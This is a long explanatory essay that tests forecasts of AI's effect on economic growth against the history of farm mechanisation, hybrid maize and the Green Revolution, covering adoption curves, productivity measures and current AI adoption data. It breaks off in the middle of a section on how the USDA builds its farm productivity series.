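# Checking AI productivity forecasts against the history of agricultural transformation

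## What the AI forecasts claim and what the farm record measures

Since shortly after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, economists and AI researchers have been forecasting AI's effect on economic growth, and their forecasts differ by a factor of several hundred. Economic growth here is the yearly rise in gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces. US GDP per person has grown steadily at roughly 2 percent a year for 150 years, as the economist Charles Jones notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. Among well-known forecasters, the most cautious expects AI to add less than a tenth of a percentage point a year to productivity growth, while the boldest talk of an economy growing by 30 percent a year. Shenk (2026), in *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*, estimates the gap between the extreme forecasts at close to a quadrillion dollars by 2035.

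Farming is the largest sector that technology has already transformed, and one of the best measured. Most people in most societies once worked the land. In rich countries only a few percent still do, and they grow far more than their ancestors did. Economists know a good deal about how quickly farmers adopted tractors and new seeds, how much output rose as a result, and what happened to wages and food prices, so we can check whether farm technology ever had effects comparable to those an AI forecast predicts. But the comparison needs a common measure, and forecasters use GDP, labour productivity and total factor productivity more or less interchangeably, over horizons from four years to a decade or more.

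Some of the disagreement concerns AI itself. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) say it arises mostly because AI researchers expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do almost any intellectual task a person can, while all but a few economists do not. Shenk adds disputes over whether regulation, liability and habit will slow adoption, and whether AI can automate invention as well as production.

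In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill and two others bet $60,000 that US output per person would grow by at least 15 percent within a single year before the end of 2033. The economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho bet $240,000 that it would not. These odds imply a 20 percent chance of such growth. Under the terms reported in Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the bettors measure growth from the previous peak, so a rebound from a slump does not count.

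### Who forecasts what

The economist Tom Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) lists fourteen forecasts published between March 2023 and September 2025. Ten put AI's contribution to annual growth at 1.5 percentage points or less, two put it between 2.5 and 2.8 points, and the other two put it at 18 and 30. The forecast of 30 comes from GATE, a model built by the research group Epoch AI. GATE's lead developer, Ege Erdil, has said that he does not expect US growth to average that much over the next ten years. According to Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth in GATE may pass 20 percent a year once AI does 30 percent of useful tasks, but it passes 30 percent only once AI does roughly 50 to 70 percent of them.

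Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate, anchors the low end. He multiplies the share of the economy that AI will affect by the cost saving there, and finds that total factor productivity (TFP, output per unit of all inputs taken together) will rise by at most 0.71 percent over ten years. For GDP, which also gains from the investment that better technology attracts, his range is 1.1 to 1.6 percent over the decade, according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*

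Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, put larger numbers into the same formula and get 0.68 points of extra TFP growth a year, within a range of 0.07 to 1.24. They also estimate by analogy that productivity growth would rise by 1.3 points a year if AI matches the electrification of Europe in the 1920s, and by 0.8 if it matches the American computing boom of the late 1990s and early 2000s. They expect this boost to fade once the whole economy has adopted AI, but allow that AI could have a lasting effect if it speeds up the discovery of ideas.

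More recent estimates fall in the middle. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, call growth of 4 to 5 percent a year a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years, but say this is not a forecast. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, simulated one world in which AI remains an assistant and another in which it replaces workers. Annual growth was higher in the replacement world by an average of 3.8 percentage points, with a median of 2.6, and they regard this as an upper bound.

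Moll and Imas were responding to much larger numbers. They cite Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, for the view that AI could bring growth of 10 to 15 percent a year, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote in *Situational Awareness* that growth could reach "30%/year and beyond" in the coming decade. Both men say "could", so these are claims about what is possible more than central estimates.

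### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios

The most detailed recent numbers come from the Anthropic Institute, part of Amodei's company. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) model the American economy as a very large collection of tasks and let AI take on some of the cognitive tasks between 2026 and 2030. For each scenario they choose the share of the economy's tasks that AI can do (20, 30 or 50 percent) and the share of that work for which people use it (20, 40 or 60 percent). Multiplying the two gives the share of work affected. They also choose how much AI raises productivity on that work, how often it works without a person, and how many new human tasks appear for each task AI takes over.

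| In 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks affected by AI | 0 | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on an affected task | – | 35% | 57% | about 120% |
| GDP growth over the year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| GDP above the no-AI path | 0 | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| TFP above the no-AI path | 0 | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| Labour's share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
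| Unemployment | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The growth rates are for the final year, and the scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027. By comparison, growth in the fastest year of the 1990s dot-com boom was 4.7 percent. Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026) compares the extreme case to the quarter-century in which China went from a poor farming country to a high-technology economy. Even that comparison may understate the extreme case, since the GATE modellers put the peak growth rates of twentieth-century East Asia at around 12 percent.

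In the extreme scenario, the average wage is higher than it would have been without AI, but cognitive workers earn 11.5 percent less and everyone else earns about a third more. Fewer people have jobs, so total labour income barely changes, and nearly all of the gain goes to the owners of capital.

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to their scenarios. They surveyed 10,980 American adults, and the answers of the 3,259 who completed every relevant question imply, at the median, an economy close to the substantial scenario. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* reports that some economists who read an early draft considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what the data already show.

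### One scale for all of them

This comparison assumes that GDP would grow by 2 percent a year without AI, so that an economy of 100 today reaches 122 in ten years, and adds each forecaster's extra growth each year. In the Anthropic scenarios, Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030, largely because they leave out advances in robotics. The ten-year figures below therefore take their gap at the start of 2030 and hold that year's growth rate for another six and a half years, an extrapolation that Korinek and colleagues did not make.

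| Forecaster | Original figure | Extra growth, points a year | GDP after ten years (today = 100) | Above the no-AI path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | GDP up 1.1–1.6% in ten years | 0.1–0.2 | 123–124 | 1.1–1.6% |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 2.4% growth in 2030 | 0.4 by 2030 | 127 | 4% |
| Aghion and Bunel, formula | 0.68 points of TFP a year | 0.7 | 130 | 7% |
| Aghion and Bunel, analogy | 0.8–1.3 points a year | 0.8–1.3 | 132–138 | 8–14% |
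| Moll and Imas | 4–5% growth | 2–3 | 148–163 | 21–34% |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | 5.4% growth in 2030 | 3.4 by 2030 | 165 | 35% |
| Amodei | 10–15% growth | 8–13 | 260–405 | 110–230% |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 15.4% growth in 2030 | 13.4 by 2030 | 385 | 215% |
| Aschenbrenner | 30% growth | 28 | 1,380 | 1,030% |

The formula row for Aghion and Bunel is somewhat too low because it treats a point of TFP as a point of GDP. Firms also invest more when technology improves, and a common rule of thumb is that each point of TFP raises labour productivity by about one and a half points. By that rule, their central estimate becomes roughly one point a year, and GDP ends about 10 percent above the no-AI path.

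Only Aschenbrenner's row clearly counts as "explosive growth", a term that authors define differently. *The Great Inflection?*, a published debate between Clancy, an economist, and Besiroglu, an AI researcher, defines it as growth of at least ten times the past century's rate, or about 20 percent a year, for at least a decade. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) sets the threshold at 30 percent annual growth in world output. Amodei's range falls below both thresholds.

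### Why levels are easier to judge than rates

Few people have a feel for the difference between 5 percent growth and 15. Moll and Imas suggest first asking how much richer the country will be in 15 years, then working out the rate. If GDP multiplies by *L* over *T* years, yearly growth is *L*^(1/*T*) − 1. An economy that doubles in 15 years, which already sounds like a lot of progress, grows 4.7 percent a year. One that grows tenfold in that time grows 16.6 percent a year, and after another 15 years at that pace it is a hundred times its original size. Korinek and colleagues report growth as a logarithmic rate, so their 15.4 percent equals 16.6 percent a year in ordinary terms. If their extreme scenario lasted 15 years, the economy would therefore grow tenfold.

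The slower growth is at first, the faster it must be later to reach the same total. If the economy grows by 2 percent a year for the next five years, it must then grow by about 6 percent a year for ten years to double within 15 years, or by almost 25 percent a year to grow tenfold in that time.

Stating forecasts as levels of GDP also shows how much small percentages can amount to. The upper end of the OECD's range for the United States is 1.3 extra percentage points of growth a year. Conversable Economist's *AI and Future Growth* (2026) calculates that after ten years this would make GDP about 13 percent larger than it would have been, or some $4.16 trillion a year in an economy of $32 trillion. In the same economy, Acemoglu's 1.1 to 1.6 percent is worth between $350 billion and $510 billion a year, though it equals only seven to ten months of ordinary growth, spread over a decade. At the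 other end, Clancy calculates that ten years of 20 percent growth would bring about 90 years of progress at the usual pace, and ten years of 30 percent growth about 130.

Farm technologies mostly raised the level of output rather than its long-run growth rate. A better seed increases harvests while farmers are switching to it. Once they have all switched, the gain remains but stops growing unless breeders supply another improved seed. Aghion and Bunel expect AI's effect on production to follow the same pattern.

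### Three farm episodes

People began to farm around 11,000 years ago in the Middle East, and later, independently, in China, Mexico and several other places. Nobody kept accounts, so the evidence consists of skeletons, settlement remains and rough estimates of population. Forecasters who take explosive growth from AI seriously rely on this evidence. Besiroglu argues that the first farming societies probably grew much faster than the hunter-gatherers before them, which would be a precedent for a great acceleration. Davidson points out that growth in world output has sped up over the last 10,000 years.

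Within a few decades of the twentieth century, tractors replaced horses and mules on American farms, and combine harvesters replaced crews of hired hands. From the 1930s farmers moved to hybrid maize, whose seed they had to buy every year. Cheap fertilizer and chemical weedkillers came into general use after the Second World War. This episode has the best data because the US Department of Agriculture publishes yearly series for farm output, inputs and total factor productivity (TFP) that go back to 1948.

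The Green Revolution, which began in the mid-1960s, was the spread of high-yielding crop varieties bred for developing countries, especially short-stemmed wheat and rice. Older varieties tended to grow tall and topple over when farmers fertilized them heavily. The new ones stayed upright and put more of their growth into grain, provided they had fertilizer and water. Asian farmers adopted them quickly, while much of Africa waited decades for varieties suited to its crops and climates. Economists have used those differences in timing to separate the effects of the seeds from other changes in the same countries.

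### Five measures of one farm

Different measures of farm output and productivity can change by very different amounts. For example, a hypothetical 100-hectare wheat farm can be compared before and after it buys tractors, better seed and fertilizer, with wheat at $250 a tonne and all prices constant.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 10 | 4 | −60% |
| Output, tonnes | 200 | 320 | +60% |
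| Yield, tonnes per hectare | 2.0 | 3.2 | +60% |
| Labour productivity, tonnes per worker | 20 | 80 | +300% |
| Value of output | $50,000 | $80,000 | +60% |
| Materials and services bought in | $5,000 | $20,000 | +300% |
| Value added | $45,000 | $60,000 | +33% |
| Cost of all inputs | $50,000 | $57,000 | +14% |
| TFP (before = 1) | 1.00 | 1.40 | +40% |

Output is the size of the harvest, which has risen by 60 percent. Yield is output per unit of land, and since the farm has not grown, it has also risen by 60 percent. Labour productivity is output per worker, and it has quadrupled because the harvest has grown while six of the ten workers have left.

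Value added is the value of the farm's output minus what the farm buys from other businesses. Refineries, seed companies and chemical plants produced the fuel, seed and fertilizer used for the new harvest, so including those inputs in the farm's contribution would count them twice. GDP is the sum of value added across the economy, so the farm's direct contribution to GDP has risen by a third.

Total factor productivity (TFP) compares output with all the inputs used to produce it. At unchanged prices, the wage bill falls from $30,000 to $12,000, land stays at $10,000, machinery rises from $5,000 to $15,000, and materials rise from $5,000 to $20,000. Total inputs rise by 14 percent and output rises by 60 percent, so the farm produces about 40 percent more per dollar of inputs, a gain that the added inputs do not explain.

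Over 40 years, these changes amount to annual growth of 3.5 percent in labour productivity, 1.2 percent in output, 0.8 percent in TFP and 0.7 percent in value added. Both an enthusiast for tractors and a sceptic could therefore support their view with an accurate figure. GDP also includes whatever the workers who left now produce in factories or offices, which the farm's accounts leave out.

AI productivity figures also measure different things. Trials of AI tools usually measure output per worker, much like tonnes per worker in farming. In one trial that Aghion and Bunel cite, customer-service staff with an AI assistant became 14 percent more productive in the first month and about 25 percent after three, but that result alone is little guide to GDP. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements assume that AI adds 1.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth, and in their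 model GDP is almost 30 percent higher after ten years, equivalent to about 2.6 points a year. In the extreme Anthropic scenario, total factor productivity is 13.4 percent above its no-AI path and GDP is 32.4 percent above, and much of the difference comes from a capital stock that is 56 percent larger.

MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares three sets of forecasts as annual TFP gains. Acemoglu's is 0.07 points, Aghion and Bunel's is 0.68, and the Anthropic scenarios are 0.12, 0.51 and 2.10. By this measure the substantial scenario, at 0.51, is less optimistic than Aghion and Bunel's forecast, although its headline growth of 5.4 percent makes it look more optimistic. Its annual figure is low partly because it averages over six years a gain that arrives mostly in the last two or three.

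### Farming as a test

People on both sides of the AI argument cite the history of farming. Aghion and Bunel give the mechanization of agriculture as an example of the kind of automation they mean. Besiroglu expects the price of knowledge work to fall as machines take it over, and compares this with agriculture's shrinking share of the economy once machines could plough and harvest. One sceptical argument, in the LessWrong forum post *On Not Feeling the AGI*, is that a modelling shortcut that predicts explosive growth from AI would also have predicted it from the automation of farming, where no such growth occurred.

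The main reason to take the farm record seriously is that it can be used to test forecasting methods. Machines and seeds took over most of the work in what had been the main occupation of most societies, which is roughly what the bolder forecasters expect AI to do to office work. In the American case and the Green Revolution, enough time has passed to see the results, so a forecaster's method can be applied to the farm data as though the outcome were unknown, then checked against what happened.

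Farming may still be a poor test of AI forecasts. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) expect AI to break with the past because AI systems able to replace people in all kinds of work would amount to a labour force that investors could enlarge by buying more chips. Tractors replaced horses and hired hands in only one sector, and they could not design better tractors.

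## How to measure how fast a technology spreads

Forecasts of AI's effect on growth depend partly on guesses about how many people will use it and how soon. Korinek and colleagues, for example, assume that people will use AI for three times as much of the suitable work by 2030 in their extreme scenario as in their modest one. We can check such guesses against the history of farming, where several technologies have finished spreading and government statisticians tracked their adoption.

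An adoption curve plots the share of farms, land or firms using a technology over time. Most look like a stretched S. A few farmers try the technology first, while many wait to see how they do. Most of the rest then switch within a few years, and the holdouts follow slowly or never.

### The logistic curve

The economist Zvi Griliches showed how to summarise such a curve in three numbers. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, studied how hybrid maize spread across 31 American states by fitting a logistic function to each state's yearly figures:

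*P*(*t*) = *K* / (1 + e^(−(*a* + *bt*)))

*P*(*t*) is the share of maize land under hybrid seed in year *t*, and e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718. *K* is the ceiling, the share at which the curve levels off, and it can be well below 100 percent because a technology may never be profitable for some users. *b* is the speed, and a larger *b* makes the S steeper. *a* only shifts the curve earlier or later in time.

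The curve never reaches zero, so it has no natural start date. Griliches used the year a state reached 10 percent of its ceiling, reasoning that farmers there could by then buy good hybrids in commercial quantities.

A little algebra turns *b* into years. Rearranging the formula gives

ln(*P* / (*K* − *P*)) = *a* + *bt*

At 10 percent of the ceiling, the left side is ln(0.1/0.9), or −2.197. At 90 percent it is ln(0.9/0.1), or +2.197. The difference is 4.39, and the right side rises by *b* each year, so going from 10 to 90 percent of the ceiling takes 4.39/*b* years. A technology with a *b* of 1 needs 4.4 years, and one with a *b* of 0.5 needs 8.8. In the early years, when *P* is small, the share multiplies by about e^*b* each year. The curve is steepest halfway to the ceiling, where it rises at a rate of *bK*/4 a year.

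The rearranged equation is a straight line, which made the curve easy to estimate with the tools of the 1950s. Griliches plotted each state's data on special graph paper and tried different ceilings until he found by eye the value of *K* that put the points in a line. He then fitted the line to the years in which the share was between 5 and 95 percent of the ceiling. In the Corn Belt, the main maize-growing region of the Midwest, the share had already levelled off, so choosing the ceiling took little guesswork.

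### Iowa and Alabama

To make hybrid maize, breeders pollinate plants with their own pollen for several generations, which produces weak but uniform lines, and then cross unrelated lines. The best crosses yield 15 to 20 percent more than ordinary maize. Griliches called hybrid maize the "invention of a method of inventing" because breeders had to repeat this work for each region. A hybrid bred for one length of growing season often fails a few hundred miles north or south.

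Iowa was among the first states to switch and Alabama among the last. The values of *K*, *b* and the start date below come from Griliches's estimates, and the other rows follow from the formulas above.

| | Iowa | Alabama |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling, *K* | 100% of maize land | 80% of maize land |
| Speed, *b* | 1.02 | 0.51 |
| Reaches 10% of ceiling | 1935.7 | 1947.8 |
| Reaches 90% of ceiling | 1940.0 | 1956.5 |
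| Years between the two | 4.3 | 8.6 |
| Steepest rise, points a year | 26 | 10 |

For Iowa, the formula gives 4.39/1.02, or 4.3 years. This fits the recorded figures well. They rose from 6 percent in 1935 to 90 percent in 1940, and the fitted curve also passes 90 percent in 1940.

Alabama reached 90 percent of its ceiling 16.5 years after Iowa reached 90 percent of its own, higher ceiling. About 12 of those years came from a later start, because Alabama farmers had no suitable hybrid to buy. The remaining four or so came from a slower switch once good seed was on sale, so conservative farmers don't explain most of the delay.

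Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, explained all three numbers largely by profit. Seed companies entered the areas with the most maize per square mile first, because selling there was cheapest, and southern experiment stations produced few useful hybrids until the mid-1940s. Once hybrids were available, a 15 to 20 percent yield gain meant more extra bushels on good land than on poor land, and more money per farm where farmers grew more maize. Farmers in high-yielding areas therefore switched faster. The ceiling was lower where many farmers could lose money on the more expensive seed.

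Griliches also tested whether measures of living standards helped explain the differences between states, and they did not. He admitted this was weak evidence against social explanations, because in the United States poor farmers usually lived where the maize land was poor.

The logistic curve has limits as a forecasting tool. Griliches regarded it as a summary of the data, and later wrote that time in this curve is "essentially exogenous", meaning that the share rises with time alone, regardless of prices or improvements in the technology. A better hybrid or a higher maize price could also raise the ceiling after an economist had estimated it.

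### Why the tractor took so long

Tractors spread much more slowly than hybrid seed. According to *What steam power and generative AI have in common*, by the economist David Deming, engineers first built steam engines for ploughing in the 1830s, and by the 1870s American farmers could buy steam traction engines, which moved without horses. Yet around 1900 manufacturers were still selling only a few thousand a year. Early steam machinery could weigh more than 30,000 pounds, broke down often and cost far more than a small farm could afford.

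The petrol engine made a smaller machine possible. Henry Ford's Fordson tractor, released in 1917, weighed a few thousand pounds and cost less than $1,000. Ford's annual production rose from about 6,000 in 1918 to 99,000 by 1926. Even so, American farms had more than 25 million horses and mules in 1920, about four per farm, and nearly 20 million in 1930. The number did not fall below 3 million until around 1960.

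Economists have offered three explanations for this delay. *The AI revolution is running ahead of the workplace* (Rinehart, 2026) summarises one by Daniel Gross of Harvard Business School, who attributes the delay to the design of early tractors. Their wheels were a fixed distance apart and could not pass between rows of growing maize without crushing the plants. Wheat farmers could use these tractors to plough and to pull harvesting machines, but maize farmers who bought one still had to keep horses for the rest of the season. Census data from 1910 to 1950 fit this account. Tractors spread through the Wheat Belt in the late 1910s and through the Corn Belt about two decades later, after manufacturers had developed general-purpose models such as the Farmall.

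The economic historians Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode put more weight on farm size. In *Reshaping the Landscape* (2001), they found that larger farms were more likely to buy tractors, and that farms with tractors then grew larger. A tractor paid only if a farmer could spread its cost over enough land, so part of the delay was the time it took to rearrange who farmed which land. For years many farms kept both a tractor and horses.

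Rodolfo Manuelli and Ananth Seshadri doubted that the delay needed a special explanation. Their *Frictionless Technology Diffusion* (2014) models farmers who know everything about tractors, can borrow freely and choose the cheapest method every year. These farmers still adopt tractors slowly, at about the historical pace, because tractors kept improving, which made an early one a poor purchase, and because farming with horses took a lot of labour, which was cheap until wages rose.

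These accounts overlap, since a tractor that can work between rows of maize is also a better tractor, but they differ on what a slow adoption curve means. Manuelli and Seshadri take it to show only that horses were still cheaper, and that faster adoption would have made farmers poorer. Olmstead and Rhode argue that farms had to change before tractors could be profitable. Gross's account best explains why neighbouring regions adopted tractors twenty years apart, which a single national wage could not explain by itself.

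### High-yielding wheat in Asia, and the wait in Africa

The Green Revolution's high-yielding crop varieties spread much faster than tractors. By 1970, about five years after the seeds arrived, farmers in four South Asian countries were growing them on nearly 10 million hectares of wheat land. By 1977–78, the seeds covered about two-thirds of those countries' wheat land.

*Two Blades of Grass* (Gollin, Hansen and Wingender, 2021) gives several reasons for this speed. Public research institutes bred the varieties and gave them away, so no company controlled the supply. Farmers could save seed from one harvest to plant the next year or sell to a neighbour, whereas growers of hybrid maize had to buy new seed every season. Breeding had also expanded. India's national rice programme made a few dozen crosses a year around 1960, while the International Rice Research Institute, which aid donors founded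 in the Philippines in 1960, averaged more than 2,500 a year in its early years. Its varieties suited Asia's irrigated rice land, and the new wheats suited the main wheat regions of Asia and Latin America.

Little of this helped farmers in sub-Saharan Africa. Many of them grew cassava and sorghum, and breeders released HYVs of these crops later and with smaller gains. Most African fields depended on rain, while the early varieties performed best with irrigation and fertilizer. Local conditions also varied widely, so breeders had to adapt varieties to each area, as they had for hybrid maize in the American South. The International Institute of Tropical Agriculture, in Nigeria, opened only in 1967, after Asian farmers had begun planting the new wheat. In Griliches's terms, adoption in sub-Saharan Africa resembled adoption in Alabama, with a later start, a slower climb and a lower ceiling for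 many years.

### How many people use AI

Estimates of AI adoption in the United States vary widely. At the end of 2025, about 18 percent of firms used AI, 41 percent of workers used generative AI for work, and 78 percent of workers were at firms that had adopted AI in some form. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen 2026) attributes most of the gap to what each survey counts. The Census Bureau surveys firms and counts each one equally. About 57 percent of American firms have fewer than five employees, and small firms use AI less than the largest ones do. Firms with 250 or more employees are under 1 percent of all firms but employ 56 percent of workers. Similarly, the share of farms with tractors doesn't measure the share of farmland worked with them.

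A worker who has asked a chatbot one question counts as a user, so economists measure the share of people who use a technology separately from how intensively they use it. The table below shows how far the two measures differ. It uses the latest figures from Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*; Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which reprints the Census series; and Willison (2026), *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, which averages Census figures by firm size.

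| Measure (United States) | Share | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms that used AI in the past two weeks | 25.0% | Nov 2026 | Kent Applied |
| The same, firms with 250 or more staff | 40.7% | Oct 2026 | Willison |
| Workers who use generative AI for work | 40.5% | Aug 2026 | Harvard University |
| Workers who use it daily | 12% | Nov 2025 | Allen |
| Work hours spent using it | 5.3% | Aug 2026 | Harvard University |
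| Work hours saved by using it | 2.1% | Aug 2026 | Harvard University |

If workers who use AI work average hours, these figures imply that a typical user spends about 13 percent of working time with it, or about five hours in a 40-hour week. Executives use it less. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, in which 69 percent of the firms used AI but the executives themselves averaged 1.5 hours a week.

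*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) describes AI adoption in August 2026 as "widespread but shallow". Workers use AI across many occupations and tasks, but in most of these, fewer than half of workers use it. Iowa farmers went through a similar stage with hybrid maize. Almost none planted all their maize land with hybrid seed the first time they tried it. Most tested a small plot, so the share of farmers who had tried hybrids was much higher than the share of land planted with them.

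Rinehart, a policy analyst, calls this AI's "Wheat Belt stage", by analogy with Gross's account of the tractor. The comparison fits some kinds of work. At the end of 2025, about 33 percent of professional-services firms and 30 percent of financial firms used AI, against 18 percent of all firms, and AI companies have automated programming first. But early tractors did much of the work on wheat farms and almost none on maize farms, whereas generative AI does a little of the work in many jobs. Most of the economy looks more like Iowa's trial plots than like the Corn Belt when it was waiting for a usable tractor.

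### Fitting a curve to AI

Nobody can yet fit AI's curve as Griliches fitted Iowa's, because adoption has not levelled off and the ceiling, *K*, is unknown. The estimate of *b* depends heavily on the ceiling assumed. The Census Bureau asks firms every two weeks whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks, and the share that had rose from 17.3 percent in mid-November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026. If every firm will eventually use AI, so that *K* is 100 percent, these two readings give a *b* of about 0.50, almost exactly Alabama's for hybrid maize. Adoption would then take nearly nine years to go from 10 to 90 percent of firms, reaching 90 percent in about 2033. If only half of firms ever use AI, *b* is 0.69, and adoption would reach 90 percent of its ceiling, or 45 percent of firms, by early 2030.

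Earlier Census figures point to a similar speed. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026) reports that the share of firms using AI was 3.7 percent in September 2023 and about 10 percent in late 2025, which also gives a *b* of roughly 0.5 with a ceiling of 100 percent. The earlier and later figures aren't directly comparable, because in November 2025 the bureau stopped asking about AI "in producing goods or services" and began asking about its use in any business function. The measured share jumped to about 18 percent without any change in what firms were doing. In October 2026, after an executive order, the bureau began asking about "Super Intelligence", with a note that the term used to be artificial intelligence. The share changed much less this time, from 24.6 percent before the new wording to 24.2 and then 25.0 percent after it.

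Data on workers are more erratic. According to *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026), 45.2 percent of workers used generative AI for work in May 2026, up from 40.7 percent the previous November, and it took up 6.3 percent of all work hours. By August the tracker's figures had fallen to 40.5 percent of workers, about the same as in November, and 5.3 percent of hours. This may be a real pause or noise in a single survey. In September 2025 an investment firm's chart seemed to show AI use falling among the largest companies, from about 14 percent to 12 percent, but over the following year, under the broader question, their share rose from about 30 percent to 40 percent.

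### What AI has done to productivity so far

*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, November 2026) is a staff paper by four economists at the Federal Reserve Board, with most of the analysis dating from June. They find that AI adoption is growing rapidly among consumers and firms, though most firms use it lightly or not at all. They judge that AI has had a small effect on national productivity growth so far. American productivity has grown faster in recent years, but they think the causes mostly predate generative AI.

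Other Federal Reserve economists reach similar conclusions from industry data. Çakır Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, find that industries with higher AI adoption have had faster productivity growth, but that adoption explains little of the national pickup, most of which came from a few industries. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, compare industries by how much of their work AI could do. Productivity grows faster in the most exposed group, which includes finance and information. If AI were driving this difference, one would expect the gap between the groups to have widened, but it has not clearly done so.

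In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives reported that AI had had no effect on productivity or employment at their own firms over the previous three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) found American executives more positive about the effects they had already seen, but the measured gains were smaller than the ones the executives perceived.

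The intensity figures help explain why the effect is so hard to find. Workers save an estimated 2.1 percent of all work hours by using generative AI. If they turned all of that time into extra output, output per hour would be about 2 percent higher, which is roughly half a percentage point of extra growth a year since ChatGPT appeared. That would matter over a decade, but it is hard to distinguish from normal fluctuations in productivity, and workers may well spend some of the saved time on other things.

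Carollo and colleagues still expect large and lasting effects. They think AI has the marks of a general-purpose technology, one that spreads widely, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. Whether they are right may depend on costs of the kind that held back tractors. Soto and colleagues point out that the chips that run AI have become much cheaper, but that firms must also fit AI into their own systems and ways of working, at a cost nobody can directly observe. If Manuelli and Seshadri's account of tractors applies to AI, cheaper and better AI will be enough to speed up adoption, but if Olmstead and Rhode's does, firms will first have to reorganise, much as farms had to grow.

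### When to start the clock

Any claim that one technology spread faster than another depends on the chosen start dates. For hybrid maize and the tractor, this choice can change the answer by a factor of four or more.

| Clock starts at | Hybrid maize in Iowa, to 90% of maize land (1940) | Tractors in the US, to the loss of nearly nine-tenths of horses and mules (1960) |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | 1908, idea of crossing pure lines: 32 years | 1830s, steam ploughing engines: about 125 years |
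| First sale | 1924, first cross sold in Iowa: 16 years | 1870s, steam traction engines: about 85 years |
| First design that suited ordinary farms | 1933, experiment-station hybrids: 7 years | Late 1930s, standard general-purpose tractor: a little over 20 years |

The last row of the table best shows how quickly farmers respond to something worth buying. The first row better shows how long an economy must wait after a breakthrough, so it is the one that matters if AI still needs breakthroughs. The Fordson falls between the second and third rows because it suited only some farms. Counting from its release in 1917 gives 43 years.

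Comparisons between AI and the personal computer depend just as much on the start date. According to Harvard University's tracker, generative AI reached about 44 percent of workers in a third of the time that personal computers took. But *What will AI mean for the labour market?*, by the Federal Reserve official Barr, estimates that it is spreading at work only about as fast as computers did after the IBM PC came out in 1981. Businesses had been using larger computers since the 1950s, so counting from 1981 makes computers seem to have spread faster than they did. Counting from the release of ChatGPT does the same for AI. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and counting from then increases the time AI has had to spread from four years to nine.

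Deming compares generative AI to steam power on the farm, which was promising but too costly and unreliable to replace horses. If he is right, the period measured in the third row has not yet begun. When he wrote, trials of chat assistants showed gains of 20 to 25 percent on particular tasks. AI systems can now do much longer pieces of work alone. Soto and colleagues report that the length of software task AI can complete has been doubling every several months, so the comparison to steam already looks wrong, at least for programming.

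Griliches dated the start of a technology's spread to when it reached 10 percent of its ceiling. By this rule, AI's start date depends on the measure of adoption. If the ceiling is 100 percent, firms passed the 10 percent mark in late 2025 under the narrower Census question, and workers passed it earlier. But Griliches measured the share of land, which is closer to the share of work hours than to the share of firms or workers. AI's share of work hours is 5 or 6 percent, so its spread has started only if the ceiling is no more than about 60 percent of work hours.

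## How to read the record of American farm output

By 1960 most American maize farmers planted hybrids, and farms had given up nearly nine-tenths of their horses and mules. Both changes are visible in the national farm accounts, but the size of the effect depends on which figure is used. Since the late 1940s farm output has grown by about 1.5 percent a year and total factor productivity (TFP) by 1.4 percent. Output per hour of farm work grew by more than 4 percent a year over most of the same period, and one recent study puts farm TFP growth at 3.3 percent. All these figures come from the same government data, and anyone who compares AI with tractors needs to know which one is comparable to the AI forecast.

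### How the Department of Agriculture builds the series

In 1960 the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) became the first federal agency to publish this kind of productivity measure. The hard part of calculating it is adding up wheat, milk and apples on one side and tractors, working hours and fertilizer on the other. USDA economists weight each product by its share of farm revenue and each input by its share of total cost:

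TFP growth = Σ *R*ᵢ*y*ᵢ − Σ *W*ⱼ*x*ⱼ

Here *y*ᵢ is the year's growth in product *i*, *R*ᵢ is its share of revenue, *x*ⱼ is the growth in input *j*, and *W*ⱼ is its share of cost. The economists average each share over the two years they compare, a method known as a Törnqvist index, so the result does not depend on the prices of one base year.

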